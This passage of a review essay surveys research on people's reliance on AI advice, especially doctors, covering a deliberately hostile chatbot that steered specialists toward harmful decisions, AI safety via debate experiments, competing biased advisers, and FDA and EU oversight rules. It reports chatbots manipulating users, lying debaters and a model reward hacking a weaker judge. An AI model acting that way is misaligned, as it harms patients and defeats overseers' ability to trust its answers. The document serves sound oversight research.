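Doctors' final choices matched the chatbot's target 83% of the time when the target was correct and 49% of the time when it was harmful. That 34-point difference overstates how well they told good advice from bad, because they would have chosen many of the correct options without any help. The experiment had no group of doctors working without the chatbot, so it can't show how much of the fall in correct decisions came from bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice. The harmful decisions are easier to interpret, because it is hard to believe that specialists working alone would have chosen harmful options close to half the time.

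Of the 190 doctors who made a harmful decision with the hostile chatbot, 141 reported nothing unusual. The other 49 noticed something odd but still made the harmful decision, although some may have noticed it only afterwards. Across the whole experiment, two doctors reported suspecting that the chatbot was systematically steering or manipulating them.

This comes close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust. The adviser's quality changed about as much as it could, and most doctors harmed by the change did not report noticing it.

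The experiment shows that a doctor's presence is a weak safeguard against a chatbot with a harmful goal. Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and the authority to decide are not enough on their own. Hospitals don't knowingly install chatbots with harmful instructions, but a chatbot might acquire such a goal through tampering or faulty training. The experiment doesn't estimate how often that might happen.

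### Does experience protect doctors?

Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience gave no clear protection. A study of skin disease led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, suggests that experience does protect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the study had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, make diagnoses with the help of an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language.

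The explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations help the public overall only when the AI is right in more than about 62% of cases. Primary care doctors were about as accurate as usual even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did.

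Xu's explanation is that experts can check an AI's reasons against what they already know, while less experienced users treat those reasons as part of the evidence. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found an even worse balance of benefit and harm among 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none.

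The two findings on experience may differ because the studies tested different people and different advisers. Xu and colleagues compared people with very different amounts of training, including many with none. Barrit and colleagues compared doctors who all had expertise in the same field, and a few extra years may make little difference once someone is a specialist. The skin tool explained an answer that happened to be wrong, whereas the hostile chatbot was working towards a harmful decision and could respond to what the doctor wrote.

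Knowledge may protect doctors better against a wrong recommendation than against a chatbot that keeps arguing for one. The critical-care doctors in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, for instance, improved on weak advice when it came as a plain recommendation. But this is only a guess, because nobody has varied the doctor's experience and the chatbot's persistence in the same experiment. The type of evidence could also matter, since a doctor can check an explanation of a rash against the rash itself but may have no such direct check for a long series of treatment decisions.

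Experience did not fully protect the doctors in the skin study either. They were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if it came with an explanation. In Everett and colleagues' trial, by contrast, doctors who saw the chatbot's opinion first made better final decisions. The two results are compatible if seeing the AI first makes doctors defer more, because Everett and colleagues' chatbot was right often enough for deference to improve decisions. Deferring as much to a less accurate chatbot would make decisions worse.

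A hospital that doesn't know how good its chatbot is on difficult cases therefore has a reason to make doctors answer first, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants who answered first accepted more wrong predictions. They were judging whether students would drop out, a subject in which most had no expertise, and a person's own answer may be a useful check only if they know something about the subject.

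### Learning from patients who recover

A doctor who can't find the flaw in an AI's advice might still learn from patients' outcomes that the advice is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors in total. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

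The labels made no difference to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment (70 minus 20) and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
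|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share who received the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share who received the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and rated it significantly more effective for them. In the second, they also believed a useless drug worked. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training did not seem to help.

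This may happen because doctors remember the number of recoveries rather than the recovery rate. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 19 recovered, and 17 of the "less sensitive" ones, of whom about 12 recovered. The recovery rate was the same in both groups, but the first group gave doctors more recoveries to remember. The label led doctors to treat more of the "highly sensitive" patients, and the additional recoveries then looked like evidence that the label was right.

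In the second experiment, doctors had to compare treated and untreated patients. Among the "less sensitive" patients, the average doctor would have seen about 8 recoveries with the drug and 13 without it. Yet the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for this group at 47. The more often they gave it to these patients, the more effective they thought it was (r = 0.57).

The errors would have hurt different patients depending on whether the drug worked. When it did, doctors withheld it from an average of 13 of the 30 patients labelled "less sensitive", and about seven of those 13 stayed ill but would have recovered with treatment. When the drug was useless, patients with the favourable label were more likely to receive it, and in a real clinic it might have replaced a treatment that worked.

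Feedback did make Jones and colleagues' students more wary of a bad adviser, but the students saw the correct answer each time. The doctors learned only whether the patient had recovered, and a single recovery does not show that the drug caused it, let alone that the label was right. To find the error, a doctor had to remember four recovery rates and compare them. Feedback in ordinary practice is usually more like what the doctors received. If a patient gets better after following a chatbot's advice, the advice may have helped, made no difference or slowed the recovery.

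In the first experiment, the doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who thought it more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat. Spillner and colleagues likewise found that reported trust was a poor predictor of how people used advice.

In the doctors' defence, they had no information about how the AI had classified the patients, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed that somebody had already validated the system. That would often be a sensible assumption in a clinic, since doctors are trained to follow established classifications, not to test them on their own patients. A warning that the system was experimental might have made them pay more attention to the recoveries. They also saw no symptoms, history or other details that could have cast doubt on a label. The experiments recruited participants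 through an online survey platform and relied on their own word that they were doctors. The AI supplied only a label, so the experiments show how hard it is to learn from outcomes even without a chatbot arguing for its advice.

### A chatbot in Kenyan clinics

In real consultations, clinicians are busy and can ignore a chatbot. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of one at 16 clinics around Nairobi owned by Penda Health, a private company with a social mission. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. They could click a button in a patient's electronic record to send the notes, with identifying details removed, to GPT-4o, which replied with possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. Between July and September 2024, staff used the system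 in 47% of 78,366 consultations.

Kenyan doctors reviewed a sample of 1,469 consultations, comparing the notes before and after the advice. They found safety concerns in 37% of the original notes, most often an unsuitable medicine or a missing diagnosis. They judged that 99% of the model's responses followed local guidelines, but 3.4% of the responses contained invented or inaccurate content. In one example, the model interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

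The advice could be valuable. When a child came in with a cough and abdominal pain, the model pointed to a history of soiling and suggested constipation. The clinician then examined the child, diagnosed constipation and started treatment with laxatives, dietary advice and a toilet routine. But in 917 consultations (62%), the clinician changed nothing in response to the model. In 362 of those, the reviewers thought the model had given useful advice about a risk in the clinician's plan.

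The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), with major safety concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

Clinicians therefore acted on 58% of the harmful advice. According to Agweyu and colleagues, they acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, meaning advice that could have reduced a risk in the original notes. Taken as R2 and R1, these figures would put discrimination at minus 36 percentage points, which is worse than chance.

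That reading is almost certainly too harsh. The researchers reviewed the 37 major cases and found that many were matters of judgement and most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who continues with a bad plan after the model approves it has not been persuaded, so judge-adviser experiments exclude such cases. The model still failed those patients, but by missing a chance to object rather than by persuading a clinician to make a mistake.

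Both percentages could be explained by clinicians mostly sticking to their original plans. They would then have ignored advice to change a risky plan, and would have seemed to follow harmful advice that matched what they already planned to do. Clinicians made no changes in 62% of consultations, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, the main problem in the Kenyan clinics was underreliance on the advice, whereas the problem in the experiments with planted errors and hostile chatbots was overreliance.

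The system may still have done more good than harm. Harmful advice was rare, so even with these lopsided rates, clinicians reduced or removed a risk in 118 consultations and took up a harmful recommendation in 67. The counts are not a full balance, because they ignore how serious each risk was. (The model itself cost about half a US cent per consultation.)

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored some good advice because they had lost confidence in the system. Its inappropriate suggestions were often ones that didn't suit the clinics, such as a test the clinic couldn't do or a medicine that wasn't on the local list. In a separate study, clinicians told researchers that answers like these had put them off. Their reaction was partly reasonable, since failing to account for which drugs a clinic has is a real limitation. But that limitation is a poor guide to whether the model is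 right about a child's constipation, and clinicians who stop trusting it altogether will miss its good advice too.

The review had no comparison group, so it could not show how patients would have fared without the system. Clinicians may also have saved it for their harder cases, or already intended to make a change before they clicked the button. Agweyu and colleagues reported in March 2026 that a controlled trial was under way in Kenya and that they expected it to provide evidence on treatment success and safety.

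## Two AI advisers arguing before a human judge

Most people in the experiments so far heard from one adviser, and many of their mistakes look avoidable. Some students followed an adviser they had just seen argue for four wrong answers, and doctors credited a useless drug with recoveries. But economists have shown that an adviser with its own aims can, without lying, steer even someone who reasons perfectly.

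### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out thinking a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge wants just verdicts and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result.

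Consider 100 such defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with a less accurate test, which flags every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones:

| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
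| Not flagged | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100, despite knowing that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. The judge's beliefs are still accurate, since exactly half of the flagged defendants are guilty and none of the others are. The rules of probability require only that these beliefs average out to the original 30%, and they do (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%). A perfect test would make the judge 100% sure of guilt in 30 cases, but 50% is enough to convict, so the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions with a test that makes the judge 50% sure in 60 cases.

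The judge gains nothing from this test. It leads to 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals, and acquitting everyone would also give 70 correct verdicts. The judge's trust in the test is still calibrated, and it is also warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the judge would not trust a worse test. If the test flagged 4 in 7 innocent defendants, the chance of guilt among those flagged would fall to 43%, and the judge would acquit them all. So if an adviser controls what a decision-maker can learn, the decision-maker's trust can be warranted and still be of no use to them.

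The prosecutor has to choose the test in advance and can't hide the result. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same example to study the value of this commitment. A prosecutor who knew the truth and could say anything would always say "guilty", so the judge would learn nothing. AI developers can make this kind of commitment, because releasing a model fixes how it will respond. A company that profits from biopsies could set its scan software to flag every cancer, plus as many harmless shadows as doctors will tolerate, and still publish the software's error rates honestly.

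### Adding an opponent

If the defence can order a test too, it can pick one that identifies a single guilty defendant among the 60 flagged ones and reveals nothing about the other 59. Only 29 of those 59 (49%) are guilty, so the judge acquits them all. Convictions fall from 60 to one, whereas the prosecutor could have secured 30 by revealing everything. The defence can hold convictions to 30 the same way, so neither side can count on a better result against a skilled opponent. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that, under certain conditions, such competition reveals the whole truth in every equilibrium (a situation in which no side can gain by changing only its own strategy).

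Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest between AI systems as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most useful true information.

In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each system has a reason to mention what the other leaves out.

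The proposal assumes that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each system's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

They also show that a short debate can settle a question far too large for the judge to check. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many are in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the opponent points out which. The system then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 steps, the argument is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

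In complexity theory, a judge limited to fast calculations can check a single adviser's answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If two opposing advisers argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is thought to be much larger. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and AI systems don't argue perfectly.

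In their first experiment, the judge was a small program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two other programs, one honest and one lying, then each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of the time. It won 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance and could adapt during the debate.

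The liar could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them. This matters because debate needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed on heads if nobody reveals the coin.

### Judges who can't read the story

The first experiments with human judges gave the advisers an advantage by letting only them read the full text under discussion. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each question with one right and one wrong answer. Each adviser could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which software checked against the story. By the end of a debate, the judge had seen an average of 3.5% of the story.

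For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The human advisers included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test with LLMs as the advisers. These are the shares of questions that the judges answered correctly:

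| Advisers and judges | No adviser | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers, human judges (2023) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 advisers, human judges (2023) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo advisers, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo advisers, LLM judge (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When GPT-4 gave the advice, debate worked no better than a single adviser, probably because GPT-4 was bad at both debating and advising alone. In debates, it repeated quotations it had already used and seldom answered its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a single GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

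Khan and colleagues then made their models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. The LLM judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. Debaters gained more from the extra persuasiveness when defending the right answer, whereas single advisers gained more when defending the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models start out poor at arguing for false answers because of their training, which leaves more room for improvement.

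Comparing debate with a single adviser makes debate look better than it would against an ordinary chatbot. Ordinary chatbots usually argue for the answer they would give anyway, and they are usually right more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) nevertheless equates a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer with a judge who has a single adviser.

### When nothing is hidden

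Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with LLMs as both advisers and judge. Debate beat a single adviser on every type of question when the single adviser's answer was assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see, but brought little or no benefit on the other questions. When the judge was the same model as the advisers, debate made its answers worse.

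The researchers also looked at cases where the single adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. The judge was about as likely to be convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent attacked the chosen answer in a debate, the judge accepted somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is right. On the questions with a hidden text, the adviser chose the right answer 88% of the time. At that rate, rejecting one more percentage point of the right answers cancels out the benefit of rejecting about seven more points of the wrong ones. The judge was more accurate on those questions with a single adviser than with two. An opponent is most useful when the first adviser is often wrong, or when that adviser's errors do much more harm than its correct answers do good.

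*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes an explanation for the mixed results: debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, the criticism adds little that the judge could not have worked out alone.

### People with opinions of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have opinions to defend, unlike a story they haven't read. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them, first judged whether specific claims were true. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, all of which could cite sources, and judged the claims again.

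Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. When the single adviser contradicted people's first answers, they switched 74.7% of the time if the adviser was right and 50.7% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell right advice from wrong only to some extent.

The published figures show that debate helped participants with mainstream views mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They switched from a right first answer to a wrong one about 13% of the time after a debate, compared with about 36% after hearing a single adviser. They corrected wrong first answers at nearly the same rate in both cases, about 43% after a debate and about 42% after a single adviser. For the sceptical participants, debate's lead over a single adviser was smaller and not statistically significant.

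Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The average squared error of their confidence was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser. People who talked to a single adviser would have had a lower error, 0.25, if they had always reported 50% confidence, as someone with no knowledge would.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known technological subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Its five experiments had 507 human judges in total, each of whom judged one question. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, among judges who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

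This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group started below chance and had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores were only 9 points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance with fewer than a hundred people in each group. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also unimpressive on questions with two options. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not improve the results.

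The experiment went worse with AI judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew most of the relevant facts already, while the small one may have been unable to assess the arguments.

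### Many advisers with different aims

The rules of a debate make the two advisers disagree. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether ordinary competition could have a similar effect. Unlike in the cooperative agreement protocols, where both sides report honest estimates, each adviser in their setting is free to pursue its own aims, and none shares the user's.

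Their example is a doctor who can consult several medical chatbots, each owned by a drug company. Every chatbot wants the patient to recover but also wants to sell its owner's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, and each chatbot adds 0.2 to the value of its own:

| | Benefit to the patient | Value to company A's chatbot | Value to company B's chatbot | Average of the chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
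| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Company A's chatbot prefers the worse drug for this patient, and company B's would do the same for other patients. But the two biases cancel out in the average, which is 0.1 too high for both drugs and so ranks them correctly. This is the condition that the theory requires of the set of advisers. If *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on are the values that the advisers put on an outcome, there must be weights, none of them negative, and a constant *c* for which:

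**user's value ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c***

The user's aims must be in or near the "convex hull" of the advisers' aims, which is the set of all weighted averages of those aims. The user doesn't need to know the weights, and no single adviser's aims need to be close to the user's.

The user gets a result about as good as a perfectly aligned adviser would have given. The proof is by contradiction. If the doctor were doing worse than that, any one of the chatbots could switch to behaving like the aligned adviser. The doctor would then learn which drug is best, whatever the other chatbots did, and would get a better outcome. Since the doctor's value is a weighted sum of the chatbots' values, at least one chatbot's outcome would improve too. That chatbot would have had a reason to switch, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

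This argument assumes that an aligned adviser could lead the doctor to the best choice by conversation, and that the doctor, knowing how every chatbot behaves, responds perfectly. Collina and colleagues relax these assumptions in two ways. In the first version, the doctor reports estimates honestly and usually picks the better option. The argument still works if, for example, the doctor's and the chatbots' evidence overlap enough to be substitutes. In the second version, the doctor tests every chatbot and then uses only the one that leads to the best results, much as a hospital tries several products before buying one. This version needs no assumption about the evidence.

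The researchers tested the condition by having an LLM rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood for the user, and under up to 100 rewordings of it, which stood for imperfect advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers' ratings was considerably closer to the user's ratings than any single adviser's were. The same held when they compared LLMs' answers to opinion polls with those of real people. In simulations of the version where the user picks one adviser, the user did at least as well as the theory predicted. Nobody took advice in any of these tests, so it remains unknown whether real companies and users would reach such an equilibrium.

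### Style, shared errors and missing evidence

An opponent protects a judge only if the judge rewards the better argument, but judges may reward style instead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without an opponent, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its scores rose as its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%) and stayed close to that level.

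This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

Style seems to have mattered less to the human judges in the debates about science-fiction stories. Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of the wrong verdicts to rhetoric, compared with 46% in which the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that more than style matters, because the judge's accuracy rose when both debaters became more persuasive. If only style mattered, the change should have helped the liar as much as the honest debater.

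A dishonest adviser can also win if its false argument is harder to refute than to make. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "obfuscated" argument, in which the opponent can do no better than guess which step is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but have nothing specific to show the judge.

Debate gives no protection against an error that both advisers share. Most of these experiments could not reveal this problem, because one debater always had the right answer. For many years, two advisers trained on US drug labels would both have believed that doxycycline stains children's teeth. They might have argued over whether the drug was worth that risk, but the judge would never have heard that the risk was unfounded. Competition between companies has the same weakness. If every drug company's chatbot overrates drugs compared with no treatment,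 any weighted average of their advice will overrate them too.

Using different models may help AI judges correct one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges false beliefs about the subject of a debate, then had panels of seven discuss it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of mixed models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from the models alone.

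The hardest objection to answer is that many decisions have no text to quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a lying debater could invent a different story. Carro and colleagues' human judges improved when the debaters had no privileged source to quote, but only to 57.6%. A scan is a favourable case because an adviser can point to the irregular edge of a shadow and the doctor can look. The choice between fluids and vasopressors for a patient with sepsis is much less favourable because it depends on what would happen under each treatment, which isn't in the patient's record.

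Two advisers could still help with such a decision by proposing a test, such as raising the patient's legs. Each would have to predict the result beforehand, much as the liar in the digit experiment had to name its digit before showing any pixels. The doctor could then check the result at the bedside.

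## The legal test of whether a doctor can check the recommendation

How U.S. law treats medical software depends partly on whether a doctor can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software, and can require evidence that a device is safe and effective before it goes on sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption.

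Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces. It must work with the kind of medical information found in test results and written reports. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend them to "rely primarily" on the software.

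Software that reads breast scans can't qualify because it analyses an image, however well it explains its results. A program that used only the radiologist's written report could qualify. Software that fails a condition is regulated as a device, not banned. The FDA therefore doesn't have to check software that meets the other three conditions if doctors can check its advice themselves.

### What the doctor must be able to see

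The FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should list the information it needs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. The guidance isn't binding, so developers can meet the condition in other ways.

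One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure. It qualifies because it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and notes any missing data. Another program suggests what to do after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. The program still fails because doctors can't see which information it used, which variables most influenced the recommendation, or whether the training cases resembled their own patients.

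The guidance does not rule out models just because they are complex. At a public meeting, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that software built on an LLM may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. The "basis" of an LLM's recommendation is less clear, since its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A doctor can still read a cited guideline and see whether it supports the advice. But if the software's explanation is that the patient's age was the deciding factor, the doctor has no practical way to find out whether that is true.

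The condition that software must not direct the decision favours lists of options over single instructions. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this condition, announcing it would not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But leaving more to the doctor doesn't always help. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study of complex sepsis cases, physicians chose the best treatment more often after a plain recommendation than after less prescriptive advice.

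### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not think that software for urgent decisions can meet the review condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review its recommendations. It also expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, which it defines to include failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as well as following wrong advice. Software that sounds an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, however clearly it explains the alarm.

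The boundary between time-critical decisions and others is vague. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from a few standard measurements, but would regulate it if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. Yet the official at the FDA meeting said that some 24-hour predictions might qualify, and that use in acute care doesn't alone determine whether a program qualifies. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

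The rule on urgent decisions at least takes into account whether doctors will check the advice in practice. For other decisions, the guidance says developers may need to test this with users, but the FDA makes no specific recommendations on what test would be enough. A developer could therefore supply all the right documents without anyone finding out whether doctors open them.

### The European rule

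Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

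American law treats a doctor's ability to check a recommendation as a reason to leave the software unregulated, whereas European law requires human oversight of the software it regulates. This requirement has no exception for urgent decisions. European law also calls for the people overseeing the software to be aware of automation bias, but a developer could arguably satisfy that with a warning that has little effect on what doctors do, since doctors can know about the bias without resisting it.

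The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties on AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Both laws assume that the right information helps people catch mistakes. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argued that experiments had so often failed to find this benefit because an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify that the answer is correct. An accurate, clear account of how the system reasoned may not do that. Fok and Weld also thought that most decisions can't be verified easily, whatever the explanation.

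A maze is an exception because if an AI draws its route to the exit, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But a chart showing that a patient's age counted heavily in an AI's recommendation of a biopsy does not show whether the patient needs one.

By this standard, some items on the FDA's list are more useful than others. Matching a patient's test results to a guideline lets a doctor verify that the guideline supports the advice. A description of the training data helps the doctor decide how far to trust the software in general, but it can't reveal a mistake about this patient. Even when the advice matches its source, the source may be wrong. The FDA accepts drug labels as a source, and for decades a doctor advised not to give doxycycline to a young child would have found that the label supported the advice.

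In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and that overreliance is often a choice to save effort. In five maze experiments with 731 people, overreliance depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a correct answer. A highlighted route reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where it saved people a lot of work. It made little difference in easier mazes, since people could check the answer without it.

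This work predates today's chatbots, but it suggests a practical test for the American rule, which is how long a doctor would take to find a mistake using the information provided. A full clinical study may technically make review possible, but few doctors will read it between patients.

### Do people who can check do so?

People check more when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

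In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people clicked them. In this study, the documents opened on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. That 37-point gap is encouraging, but the study had no group without access to the documents, so it can't show how much the documents contributed. Some of the gap may also reflect what people already believed, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the verdict.

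About two-thirds of the participants also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty about it. Neither kind significantly changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the documents (55–57%, compared with 83% of those without one). Some people seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

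People who reported more trust in the AI based their decisions more often on its explanations (r = 0.26) and less often on the evidence (r = −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the researchers measured trust only at the end, so people could also have lost trust because the evidence exposed the AI's mistakes. If trust does reduce checking, a year of reliable performance may leave a system's users poorly prepared for a failure.

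Participants who opened a document also did not necessarily assess it properly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics, a check that a wrong document full of numbers might easily have passed.

### How a clear explanation can backfire

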